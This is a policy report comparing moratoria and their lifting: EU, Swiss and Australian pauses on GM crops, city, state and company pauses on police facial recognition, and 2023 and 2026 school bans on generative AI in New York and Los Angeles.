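The European Union approves genetically modified (GM) crops for all its members, but a government can prohibit growing an approved crop on its own territory. The Union adopted this opt-out in 2015, after years of stalled approvals. Switzerland, which is not a member, began a five-year pause on growing GM crops in 2005 and has extended it five times. Australian states paused the growing of a GM crop that the national regulator had approved, and most have since lifted their pauses.

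Most GM crops carry a gene from another species that lets them survive a weedkiller or make a protein that kills insects. American farmers adopted them quickly in the late 1990s. Herzog and Parson report that several scientific reviews have found the risks of GM crops to health and the environment to be similar to those of conventional crops. Many Europeans still objected to them. Mad cow disease had damaged public trust in the food industry, Green parties had political influence, and some opponents disliked large agricultural companies at least as much as they feared the plants.

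### A moratorium that officially did not exist

Under a 1990 European law, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop first applied in one country. If other governments objected, the decision went to the Union, where approval needed a qualified majority, with larger countries having more votes.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to do so. Seven other governments promised only to be very cautious. Herzog and Parson count all twelve as suspending approvals, but according to InforMEA, a World Trade Organization panel later attributed the stoppage to five governments, the European Commission or both. The Commission, the Union's executive, shared the responsibility because the 1990 law let it approve a crop itself if ministers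 failed to act, and it chose not to use that power.

The European Union never formally adopted a moratorium and always denied having one. Its lawyers described the delays as the "reasonable attitude of a prudent government" dealing with scientific uncertainty. The denial was probably convenient, because a declared suspension would have been easy to challenge. European law required officials to decide on each application, and trade rules forbade undue delay.

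But because nobody admitted to the pause, nobody had to define its scope or commission the research that might end it. Herzog and Parson conclude that the pause did little to settle the dispute over risk, partly for this reason and partly because many opponents had objections beyond safety and distrusted the experts who assessed it.

Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the pause as a political decision to approve nothing until the Union had agreed on stricter regulation. The Union then adopted a directive in 2001 that limited approvals to ten years at a time and made public consultation and monitoring compulsory. Two regulations followed in 2003, covering food and animal feed, labelling, and the tracing of GM products from farm to shop.

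The first approval came in May 2004 and allowed companies to import a sweet maize called Bt-11 as food, but not to plant it. Governments had deadlocked again, and this time the Commission used its power to decide. The new laws met the five governments' stated conditions but did not persuade every opponent, so the pause ended mainly because the Commission was now willing to act without a majority.

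Herzog and Parson suggest that the long stalemate may still have helped by wearing both sides down until they could accept a compromise. This is hard to test, and any such effect was slow, since the compromise came eleven years after the first approval.

### The trade ruling of 2006

In August 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, brought a case at the World Trade Organization. They alleged that approvals had been suspended since October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. Three years later, the WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, when the panel was set up, although the European Union had categorically denied it (WTO (2006)).

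The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay other decisions. It therefore asked whether the Union had taken too long, and did not judge whether GM crops were safe. IISD reports that the panel found undue delay in the handling of 24 products. The panel also ruled against several countries that had banned products the Union had already approved, because they had not based the bans on proper risk assessments.

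The panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium because the approval of Bt-11 maize had already ended it in 2004. The ruling came too late to shorten that pause, though it may have made another undeclared one less attractive. The Union had also weakened its defence by denying that the moratorium existed, since it is hard for a government to argue that a pause was a reasonable temporary measure while it wrote safety rules if it also says there was no pause.

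### How the 2015 opt-out works

Governments continued to disagree over planting under the new approval system. Some banned approved crops under clauses meant for new evidence of danger, although safety was only one of their concerns. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed an insect-resistant maize called 1507, but they fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) tried to separate safety assessment and approval, which the Union would continue to handle for all members, from the decision whether to allow cultivation, which each member could make for its own territory. Farmers may therefore grow an approved crop by default, and a pause applies only in countries that opt out.

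A government has two ways to opt out. The easier one is available while the Union is considering a crop or renewing its approval. Within 45 days of receiving the safety assessment, the government can ask the Commission, without giving a reason, to leave out all or part of its territory. The company then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the final approval excludes that territory.

If the company does object, or if the government missed the deadline, the government can pass its own restriction once the Union has approved the crop. This route has more conditions. The restriction must be proportionate, must not discriminate between domestic and foreign products, and must rest on "compelling grounds". The directive lists seven examples:

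- environmental policy
- town and country planning
- land use
- social and economic effects
- keeping GM material out of other products
- agricultural policy
- public policy, which a government may use only alongside another ground

None of these grounds may conflict with the Union's own assessment of environmental risk. If that assessment found that an approved maize does not harm butterflies, a government can't restrict the maize because it believes otherwise, but it can do so to protect a particular landscape or a traditional way of farming. The government sends a draft to the Commission and waits 75 days, during which it must make sure that nobody plants the crop. The Commission may comment, but the government does not have to follow its advice. The restriction can last as long as the Union's approval does.

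Opting back in is simpler. A government that used the first route asks for its territory to be included again, and the Commission amends the approval without needing the company's consent. The opt-out covers only cultivation, so a country can't use it to keep out imported GM food or feed, and it should not prevent research.

Since April 2017, the directive has also required countries that grow a GM crop to take measures near their borders to keep it from spreading into neighbours that prohibit it, unless geography makes this unnecessary.

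### Nineteen countries opt out

Until 3 October 2015, governments could also use the easier route for crops the Union had already approved. According to The Conversation, this applied to one approved maize, Monsanto's MON810, and eight pending applications. MON810 makes a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar.

Nineteen of the 28 EU member states, listed by Down To Earth, asked to exclude all or part of their territory from the cultivation of genetically modified crops. Seventeen applied for the whole country, although Germany made an exception for research. Belgium applied only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so English farmers could still grow the crops.

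CMS Law-Now (2015) reported that month that no company seemed to have objected, but the law firm warned that companies might later resist and make governments justify themselves, especially over new crops. None of the five countries then growing GM maize opted out, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). The requests therefore did not affect existing crops, and companies had little reason to fight over MON810.

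By 2025, ten years after the directive, the Union had approved no new GM crop for planting. Supporters of the directive had expected the opt-out to unblock EU-wide approvals, since governments that could keep a crop out of their own territory would have less reason to block it for others. In 2017 governments again failed to reach a qualified majority for or against 1507 and another insect-resistant maize. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* explains that the Commission has to take the final decision after such a deadlock, but the Commission left both crops unapproved.

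Europe's rules have worked more like a Europe-wide pause on planting any genetically modified crop other than MON810, although on paper the default is permission and each government has a right to pause. The right to opt out did not make governments more willing to let others go ahead. They may have kept voting against crops they could have excluded from their own territory because pollen and harvested grain cross borders, or because their voters would have taken a yes vote as an endorsement.

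### Which gene-edited plants a country can refuse

Gene editing has since made it possible to alter a plant without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the Union's highest court ruled that the GM laws covered gene-edited plants. The Union has loosened those laws for plants whose changes come from targeted editing or from genes that breeders could have crossed into them.

The Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026) describes the two categories into which the new regulation sorts these plants. Category 1 is for plants with changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. Once officials have confirmed that a plant qualifies, the GM laws no longer apply to it. Category 2 is for plants with more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, though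 the assessment can be lighter than for other GM crops. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) notes that a plant edited to survive a weedkiller or to make a known insecticide always goes into category 2.

Governments can opt out of the cultivation of category 2 plants, but not category 1 plants. Member governments added this opt-out during the negotiations; the Commission had not proposed it (Agence Europe). A country can still take emergency measures against a category 1 plant that turns out to be dangerous, as it can against any other plant. It may also need to protect organic farms, especially on islands, because organic farmers are not allowed to use plants from either category.

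A practical argument for refusing an opt-out from category 1 is that inspectors may have no test to tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one if breeding could have produced the same DNA. The Council of the European Union acknowledges this difficulty for some edited plants. A national ban would then depend on paperwork, although seed labels and a public database should improve that paperwork. The argument for allowing an opt-out is that the 2015 opt-out was never meant only for crops with detectable risks. A government that wants to preserve traditional farming has the same reason to refuse a category 1 plant as a category 2 plant, but it can no longer ban the category 1 plant.

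When the governments voted in April 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia opposed the regulation, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the European Union). Four of the six opponents had used the opt-out in 2015, when the other two, Romania and Slovakia, were among the five countries growing GM maize.

Slovakia has sued the European Parliament and the Council over the EU's new regulation on gene-edited plants, and a German organic breeding association and other applicants have brought another case, according to the campaign group GMWatch (*Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). In September 2026 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, complained that there was no evidence for assurances that the plants were nothing to worry about (TASR's *PM Fico*). The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from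 17 July 2028, and the European Commission says the existing GM rules cover edited plants until then.

### Switzerland's five-year pause

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a constitutional amendment that barred Swiss farms from using GM plants and animals for five years. Nearly 56 percent voted in favour, with a majority in every canton, although the government had recommended rejecting the amendment. Scientists could still apply to run field trials, and companies could still apply to import GM food.

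Parliament has moved the end date five times since.

| New end date | Time added | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Three years | To wait for the results of a national research programme |
| December 2017 | About four years | To prepare rules for keeping GM and other crops apart |
| December 2021 | Four years | Farmers and consumers still showed little interest in GM crops |
| December 2025 | Four years | To decide how to treat gene-edited plants |
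| December 2030 | Five years | To finish a separate law on gene-edited plants |

The first extension had a clear condition, and researchers met it. In 2012 the national programme reported finding no harm to health or the environment from the GM plants it had studied. It also found that the crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit. Parliament extended the pause again that December.

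This resembles the end of the radioactive dumping moratorium, when governments set aside a reassuring report because they had come to oppose the practice. But the Swiss report also gave legislators a defensible reason to wait, since farmers would lose little from a few more years without a crop if it would not earn them much. Many farmers also valued being able to sell their food as GM-free. The main Swiss farmers' union supported the pause even though it restricted the union's own members. By contrast, flu researchers and whalers, who stood to lose work or income from their pauses, pressed to resume.

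The later reasons were less convincing grounds for a temporary measure. The government drafted rules for separating GM fields from others, including possible special GM zones, but parliament declined to adopt them when it approved the extension to 2021. A lack of rules can justify a pause while they are being written, but legislators who reject the rules can't keep citing their absence in good faith. By the next extension, the argument had moved to gene editing, which hardly anyone had in mind in 2005. The government published a draft law on edited plants for consultation in April 2025.

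The Swiss pause, originally set for five years, will have lasted a little over 25 years by the end of 2030. Its expiry dates have still had some effect, because the pause would have ended on schedule if parliament had done nothing. Its supporters therefore had to find a new majority for each extension, whereas a minority could keep the whaling moratorium going. The Swiss case illustrates how a fixed term can force a debate without making the pause any more likely to end.

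Research continued, but at extra cost. Bernauer and colleagues (2011) found that for every euro spent on research in field trials of GM wheat, which opponents had vandalised, a further 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on government supervision. Most of the extra cost came from hostility to the trials, so exempting research from a pause may not be enough to keep the research going.

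### Australia lifts its pauses state by state

In 2003 Australia's national gene technology regulator approved GM canola, an oilseed crop, as safe to grow. The regulator considers only health and the environment. National policy leaves marketing questions to the states, which may set aside areas for GM or non-GM crops to protect their trade. The main canola-growing states stopped farmers from planting GM canola because they feared that foreign buyers would reject their grain. Queensland and the Northern Territory imposed no pause.

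| State | How it loosened its pause |
|---|---|
| Victoria | Let the pause on canola expire in February 2008 |
| New South Wales | Approved GM canola in 2008 and let the rest of its moratorium lapse in July 2021 |
| Western Australia | Exempted cotton in one district in 2008 and all GM canola in 2010, then repealed the law in 2016 |
| South Australia | Lifted the pause on the mainland in 2020 but kept it on Kangaroo Island |
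| Tasmania | Has kept its pause, now due to end in November 2029 |

Because the states reviewed their pauses at different times, the later ones could learn from the earlier ones. In 2007 a Victorian panel led by the immunologist Gustav Nossal concluded that the grain industry could keep GM and non-GM canola apart. By the time South Australia reconsidered its pause, farmers in neighbouring Victoria had been growing and selling both kinds for a decade. A national pause would have produced no such evidence, though Australia would have had it sooner if the whole country had allowed the crop in 2003.

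South Australia voted in 2017 to extend its pause to 2025. A new government, elected the next year, commissioned a review and then tried to lift the pause by regulation, but the upper house of the state parliament blocked the attempt. In 2020 the government and the Labor opposition agreed on a compromise to end the pause on the mainland and give local councils six months to apply to remain free of GM crops.

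The councils' right was much weaker than that of a European government. A council had to consult its residents, including farmers and food businesses, and could argue only that staying GM-free would help local trade. The state's agriculture minister then decided, after advice from an expert committee. Eleven councils applied, and in early 2021 the minister, David Basham, refused them all. Farmers could plant GM canola across the mainland that season.

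In Europe, by contrast, nineteen countries asked to opt out of growing GM crops in 2015, and none had to prove that it would benefit. The councils failed partly because of their own circumstances. A few were suburban or grew little canola, and a single council would have found it hard to run a separate supply chain for its grain. The rules also made failure likely, because the councils had to show a commercial gain from staying GM-free, which they valued partly for other reasons, and had to persuade a minister whose government had wanted to lift the pause everywhere.

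Tasmania, by contrast, extended its moratorium on GM crops for ten years in 2019. Its government regards GM-free farming as part of the island's reputation for clean food. An island can also keep GM and non-GM crops apart more easily than a mainland council can, which helps explain why South Australia kept its ban on Kangaroo Island.

### What waiting cost the growers

In *The economic and environmental cost of delayed GM crop adoption*, Biden, Smyth and Hudson (2018) estimated the cost of the Australian pauses by comparing what farmers actually planted up to 2014 with what they would have planted if the main canola states had allowed GM canola from 2004. To estimate how quickly farmers would have switched, they used records from Canada, where growers had taken up the crop in the 1990s, and fitted an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The comparison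 covered yields, weed control costs and the chemicals used.

Canola farmers lost an estimated 485.6 million Australian dollars and 1.1 million tonnes of harvest because of the delay. They also applied an estimated 6.5 million kilograms more of the active ingredients in pesticides than they would have with the GM crop.

Smyth held a research chair at the University of Saskatchewan that seed and pesticide companies helped to fund, and Hudson was an agricultural consultant. Both had some interest in the answer, which is a reason to examine their assumptions closely. The most doubtful is the comparison with Canada. Many Australian growers already used a conventionally bred canola that tolerated another weedkiller, so they had less to gain by switching. In 2015, several years after the three largest canola states had lifted their pauses, GM varieties still covered only about a fifth of the country's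 canola land. The true loss was probably smaller than the estimate, but it is unlikely to have been zero, because some farmers switched as soon as they could.

The economist Kym Anderson, who carried out the South Australian review, produced a lower estimate for that state: the pause had cost its canola growers at least 33 million Australian dollars between 2004 and 2018, and would cost them at least another 5 million if it continued to 2025. South Australia grows much less canola than Western Australia, which explains part of the gap between the two totals. Anderson worked for a government that wanted to reconsider the pause, but he did not sell the crop himself.

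Buyers usually pay more for non-GM canola, often by tens of dollars a tonne, partly because European biodiesel makers want it. Supporters of the bans argue that farmers earn more by staying GM-free. But growers in Victoria and Western Australia can earn this premium without a statewide ban if grain companies store the two kinds separately. Anderson therefore compared South Australian grain with non-GM grain from neighbouring states, and found that buyers paid no more for the South Australian grain.

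He found one exception, on Kangaroo Island, where growers sold non-GM canola to Japanese customers at a higher price. Because the island is separated from the mainland by sea, that premium was a reason to keep the pause there even if the mainland's ended. Tasmania's case is harder to judge because its government hopes a GM-free reputation helps sell beef, honey and other foods that have no GM version, and canola price comparisons can't show whether it does.

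Average prices also don't show the cost to individual farmers when separation fails. In 2010, the first season after Western Australia exempted GM canola, wind blew cut plants from Michael Baxter's farm onto the organic farm of his neighbour, Steve Marsh. Marsh's certifier withdrew organic status from about 70 percent of his land. Marsh sued for 85,000 Australian dollars in losses, but the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014, finding that Baxter had done nothing wrong by growing and harvesting a lawful crop in the ordinary way. When the state lifted its pause, it had set no rule requiring farmers who grew GM canola to compensate their neighbours for such losses.

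## Police use of facial recognition: company and city pauses since 2019

People outside a police department can't easily tell whether an officer has run a photograph through facial recognition software. This has made pauses on the technology and the rules that replaced them equally hard to enforce. San Francisco banned its police from using the software in 2019. In June 2020, three large technology companies said they would not supply it to American police, each on different terms. Virginia and New Orleans soon restricted their police's use of it, then loosened the restrictions in 2022.

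The software measures the face in one picture and compares it with a database, usually of mug shots, driver's licence photos or social media pictures. It returns the closest matches, and a person decides whether any of them is the suspect.

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. One program misclassified 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Identifying a suspect is a different task, which involves matching faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many face-matching programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake one person for another when both were Black or Asian as when both were white.

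Many facial recognition programs now score well in NIST's tests. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) lists software from at least ten developers that recognised the right person at least 98 percent of the time on several sets of photographs. Even so, by May 2025 police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after false matches, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

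### How three companies stopped

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM (2020) told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reports that IBM would continue to support existing customers. The phrase "general purpose" also seems to have left the company free to build systems for particular clients. IBM named no condition for returning to the market, so its decision was more an exit than a pause.

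Two days later Amazon barred police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition program, for one year (Vanian, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, 2020). Amazon hoped that Congress would write rules in that time, but Congress did not. In May 2021, a few weeks before the year was up, the company extended the pause "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Because the extension had no end date, Amazon no longer had to decide publicly by a set time whether to continue the pause, and could end it whenever it liked.

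Microsoft announced on 11 June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition software to American police departments until a national law governed its use. It had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so it gave up only future sales. Like President Clinton's pause on nuclear tests, Microsoft's pause depended on an outside event that might never happen. Almost five years later, the Post found that there were still no federal regulations on how local police use AI.

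The announcements by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft probably prevented few searches, because most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, as The Independent noted when Amazon extended its pause. The Virginia State Police, for example, used a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company. By contrast, the geneticists who called for the 1974 pause included many of the people best able to do the experiments.

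### Virginia sets an accuracy threshold

Virginia's legislators voted unanimously in 2021 to stop local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature later passed a law expressly allowing it. The restriction did not cover the State Police. According to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*, the head of the state sheriffs' association complained that the final version dropped a local option with public input that earlier versions had included.

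The legislature reversed its position in March 2022, eight months after the restriction took effect. Several members said they had always regarded it as a temporary measure to give them time to evaluate the technology (Insurance Journal, 2022), though the 2021 law contained no end date.

Virginia's new law let police use facial recognition software for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a crime victim or a dead body. They could not use it to track people in public in real time, or use a match to justify a warrant. Departments had to publish figures on their searches every year, and an operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime. The software had to score at least 98 percent in a NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups (Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5. Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*).

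An accuracy threshold is attractive as a condition for lifting a pause because an independent laboratory can check it, but Virginia's measured only part of the risk. A score of 98 percent means that when a burglar's photograph is in the database, the program picks out the burglar in 98 of every 100 searches. The score doesn't show what happens when the burglar is not in the database and the closest match is an innocent person. For database searches, the state relied on a test with no minimum similarity score, and a program run this way always returns somebody.

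A program could also qualify without taking that test. State officials accepted good scores on one-to-one comparisons, in which the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. Police, however, usually need to search a whole database. The law also set no numerical limit for "minimal" differences between groups.

The ACLU of Virginia's *Joint letter opposing facial recognition tech* (2022) objected that NIST's methods did not reflect how police use the technology. One legislator gave the example of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after the software matched his driver's licence photograph to grainy footage of a shoplifter. The state's purchasing office accepted part of the objection, telling police chiefs that fair results also depended on trained examiners and sound investigation.

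Better accuracy is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The technology can't have changed much in eight months, and the ACLU acknowledged in its letter that it had already scored 98 percent. The threshold excluded less accurate products without requiring anyone to wait for the technology to improve.

The evidence that the safeguards won votes is stronger. The bill's sponsor, Scott Surovell, defended it by pointing to the limits on warrants, and other supporters praised its "guardrails". Majorities of both parties in both chambers voted for it, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The association represents companies that sell facial recognition equipment, but the votes are public record.

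### Permission with an end date

Virginia legislators asked for a review of how police had used facial recognition, including its accuracy for different groups. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. The State Police also reported no use and gave up their system in March 2024.

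The reviewers then surveyed 199 local and campus departments and received 154 usable replies. Three departments said they had used the software without reporting it. Two had withheld the information to protect continuing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report. The true number may be higher, since a department that had broken the rules had little reason to admit it in a survey.

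Most departments, 132 in all, had never considered using the software. About half of these said they lacked the money, and only eight cited difficulty complying with the state's rules, so the rules probably did not deter many departments. The chance of another change in the law deterred at least one, which called the rules "a moving target" and refused to spend tax money on "unknown moves by the legislature".

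The department had a point, because the 2022 law was temporary and expired on 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The 2021 restriction now applies again to campus police (Code of Virginia, *§ 23.1-815.1. Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*). It should also apply again to local police, since the 2022 law had replaced their restriction too. The 2021 restriction never covered the State Police, and the section that barred them from live tracking was also due to lapse on 1 July 2026.

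Virginia put an end date on its permission for police to use facial recognition, whereas Switzerland had put one on its pause on GM crops. Supporters of police use therefore had to win a new majority to extend the permission. A temporary permission suits a technology whose risks are uncertain, as long as someone uses the technology enough to produce evidence before the permission expires, but hardly anyone in Virginia did. The expiry date may have been part of the reason, because a department that bought a system in 2023 could count on only three years of lawful use.

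### New Orleans lifts its ban as killings rise

The New Orleans City Council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, a local news site had revealed that officers were using it, which officials had denied for years (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). Even the police superintendent had apparently not known. Council members described the ban as a baseline and said they would add restrictions later (Verite News, *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months*, 2023).

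The New Orleans City Council loosened its ban on police use of facial recognition after nineteen months. Killings had reached numbers last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina, and in July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software to investigate 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). Mayor Cantrell called it a "force multiplying tool" that would help take dangerous criminals off the streets (City of New Orleans, *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance*, 2022).

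The council added most of its safeguards two weeks after that vote. Of their three sponsors, two had voted against lifting the ban and the third had been absent. The new safeguards therefore can't have persuaded the majority, although new safeguards probably did in Virginia. The evidence that rising crime drove the decision is strong, since the mayor and police leaders gave it as their reason and the vote came while crime was rising.

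The sponsors had wanted a judge to approve every search, but the council dropped the requirement after judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked. "If they don't understand the technology then why did we even pass this," one resident asked, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The council did require quarterly reports on searches and arrests, and it barred police from using the software to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

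For each search, officers had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Verite News found that the searches led to no arrests in the first nine months. The Post cites a federally mandated audit from 2023 in which investigators complained that the process took too long and often produced no match. In *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’*, Ng (2023) reported from police records that most searches failed to identify anyone and that police used the technology mostly on Black people.

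By May 2025 the official searches had contributed to only one arrest. Violent crime in New Orleans had fallen to a historic low, as it had in much of the country. The council had good reason to worry about killings in 2022, but there is no sign that the searches it authorised helped reduce them.

### The cameras outside the rules

Officers had found a faster source of matches in Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It began installing facial recognition cameras outside businesses in early 2023. The Post reported that more than 200 of them scanned passers-by for people on a list Lagarde had compiled. When a camera found a likely match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

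The council's rules forbade police to use facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". Project NOLA claims its cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests, but nobody can verify the number because neither the city nor the group publishes a full record. None of the cases the Post examined appeared in the police reports to the council. Council members who relied on those reports would have concluded that officers hardly used the technology.

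The district attorney, Jason Williams, argued that an alert from Lagarde was no different from a tip from a resident looking out of her window. That might fairly describe an unsolicited alert, but detectives also sent Lagarde pictures and asked him to find people. In one case he identified a man suspected of snatching a phone, added him to the watch list and alerted police when a camera detected him.

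The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the app's alerts in April 2025 until she could be sure they complied with the law. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed locations to officers by phone, text and email. In July the council was considering an ordinance to authorise the live system (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*), but it did not pass one.

*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails that show officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, presumes the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges he has no proof. The police department dismissed a complaint about these requests, reasoning that asking Lagarde to run a search did not count as "use" of facial recognition. If that reading is right, officers can avoid the council's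 rules by having someone else operate the software.

Better technology seems to have mattered more here than in either public vote. Stanley recalls that police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition in 2001 and dropped it after it failed to identify anyone on their list. Lagarde's cameras can pick out a face from about 700 feet away. American police had mostly avoided live recognition for two decades without a national rule, which was easier while the systems didn't work.

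San Francisco kept its ban, but the Post found that officers there also got around it by asking police in neighbouring towns to run searches for them. It found that officers in Austin, Texas, had done the same despite their city's ban. A city can punish officers for such requests only if it finds out about them, and the department that runs the search answers to a different government.

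## Schools, journals and ministries that banned generative AI and then changed course

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, schools, scientific journals and government departments began to restrict generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Much like the cities that banned facial recognition, they could block a program on their own computers but could not easily tell whether someone had used it elsewhere. Several loosened their rules within a year or two. The two largest American school districts did so in 2023, then imposed wider bans in September 2026.

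### New York's first ban

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City followed in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). New York's block covered the school system's devices and networks. Officials said they worried about students' learning and about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Schools could ask for access to teach students about the technology, so the block was a default pause with exemptions.

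The block had no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. In May 2023 David Banks, then chancellor of the city's schools, reversed it. He wrote in the education news site Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He also argued that students would need to understand it in their future work.

Banks could have given both reasons in January. Nobody could have measured ChatGPT's effect on a full school year by May, so he was not responding to new evidence about learning. The city had not used the four months to write rules either. It announced an AI policy lab that October, as Klein (2023) reports in *180 Degree Turn*, and published preliminary guidelines only in March 2026. Some schools wrote their own policies while they waited, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

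The Los Angeles school district replaced its block with conditions. Students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship and reviewing the district's rules on responsible use, a spokesperson said in K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

### The bans of September 2026

New York City's draft guidelines of March 2026 sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Teachers could not use it to decide grades or discipline but could use it to plan lessons. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that critics called this vague and thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and told principals to stop buying software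 until he had revised it.

On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from 2-K, its programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the system's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school students may use AI only in approved programmes.

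The same day, the Los Angeles school district surprised its own board by disclosing a moratorium on AI use by students of all ages. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting, and parents who had come to demand one had to rewrite their speeches. Board member Nick Melvoin did not oppose the pause but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

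| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the pause | The mayor and the chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Students covered | 2-K through eighth grade, with tight limits in high school | All grades |
| What it covers | Software with generative AI for students | Generative AI on district devices |
| Who can grant exceptions | Special education teams for individual students; the central office for high school pilots | No procedure announced with the moratorium |
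| What comes before a decision on its future | A report from an advisory coalition, due in April 2027 | A committee's recommendations to the board by the end of the school year |

New York's pause has several exceptions. The team that writes a disabled student's support plan decides what assistive technology the student needs, and the law requires the district to provide it. This can include eye-tracking software that lets a student with severe cerebral palsy write papers. Students learning English can keep using translation tools, and high school students on career courses may use AI when a teacher supervises them.

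Any high school can also apply to join one of five pilots, and officials review each application individually, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Elementary and middle schools can't apply. The pilots can include at most 50,000 students, in up to five classes per school. In one program, students get 20 minutes a week of coaching on maths problems, and in another they get 15 minutes a week of help finding evidence in a text.

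Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, would rather let schools or communities set their own policies, since views differ within a large district. Lincoln Restler, a city councilman, supported the New York ban by saying that a small group in the education department had pushed an AI reading program on a school whose parents, teachers and principal did not want it. His complaint fits Jones's view better, because a right for schools to refuse such programs would have solved that problem without stopping other schools from using them. But it would not have satisfied parents who objected to AI in a school that welcomed it.

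### When the school pauses end

Mayor Zohran Mamdani called New York's moratorium "by design a finite one-year policy". Parents had asked for two years. Asked about the difference, he said the city would extend or amend the policy if the year's results and the views of principals, teachers and students warranted it, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). He did not say what results would be good enough to end the moratorium.

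The end date of the Los Angeles moratorium is uncertain. Officials said the moratorium applied to the current school year, but also told board members that AI would be unavailable "until further notice". If the board can't agree on new rules by the summer of 2027, administrators could cite the second statement to continue the pause.

Both districts may find it harder to reverse course than they did in 2023. Parents had barely organised then, but several groups now campaign for these restrictions, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to resist any rollback. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

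### Could evidence about learning lift the pause?

Mamdani said that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Few better studies exist that could inform a decision to end the ban. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review that found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect among 1,686 papers. Such a study has to compare students who use a tool with similar students who don't, ideally after assigning them to the groups at random.

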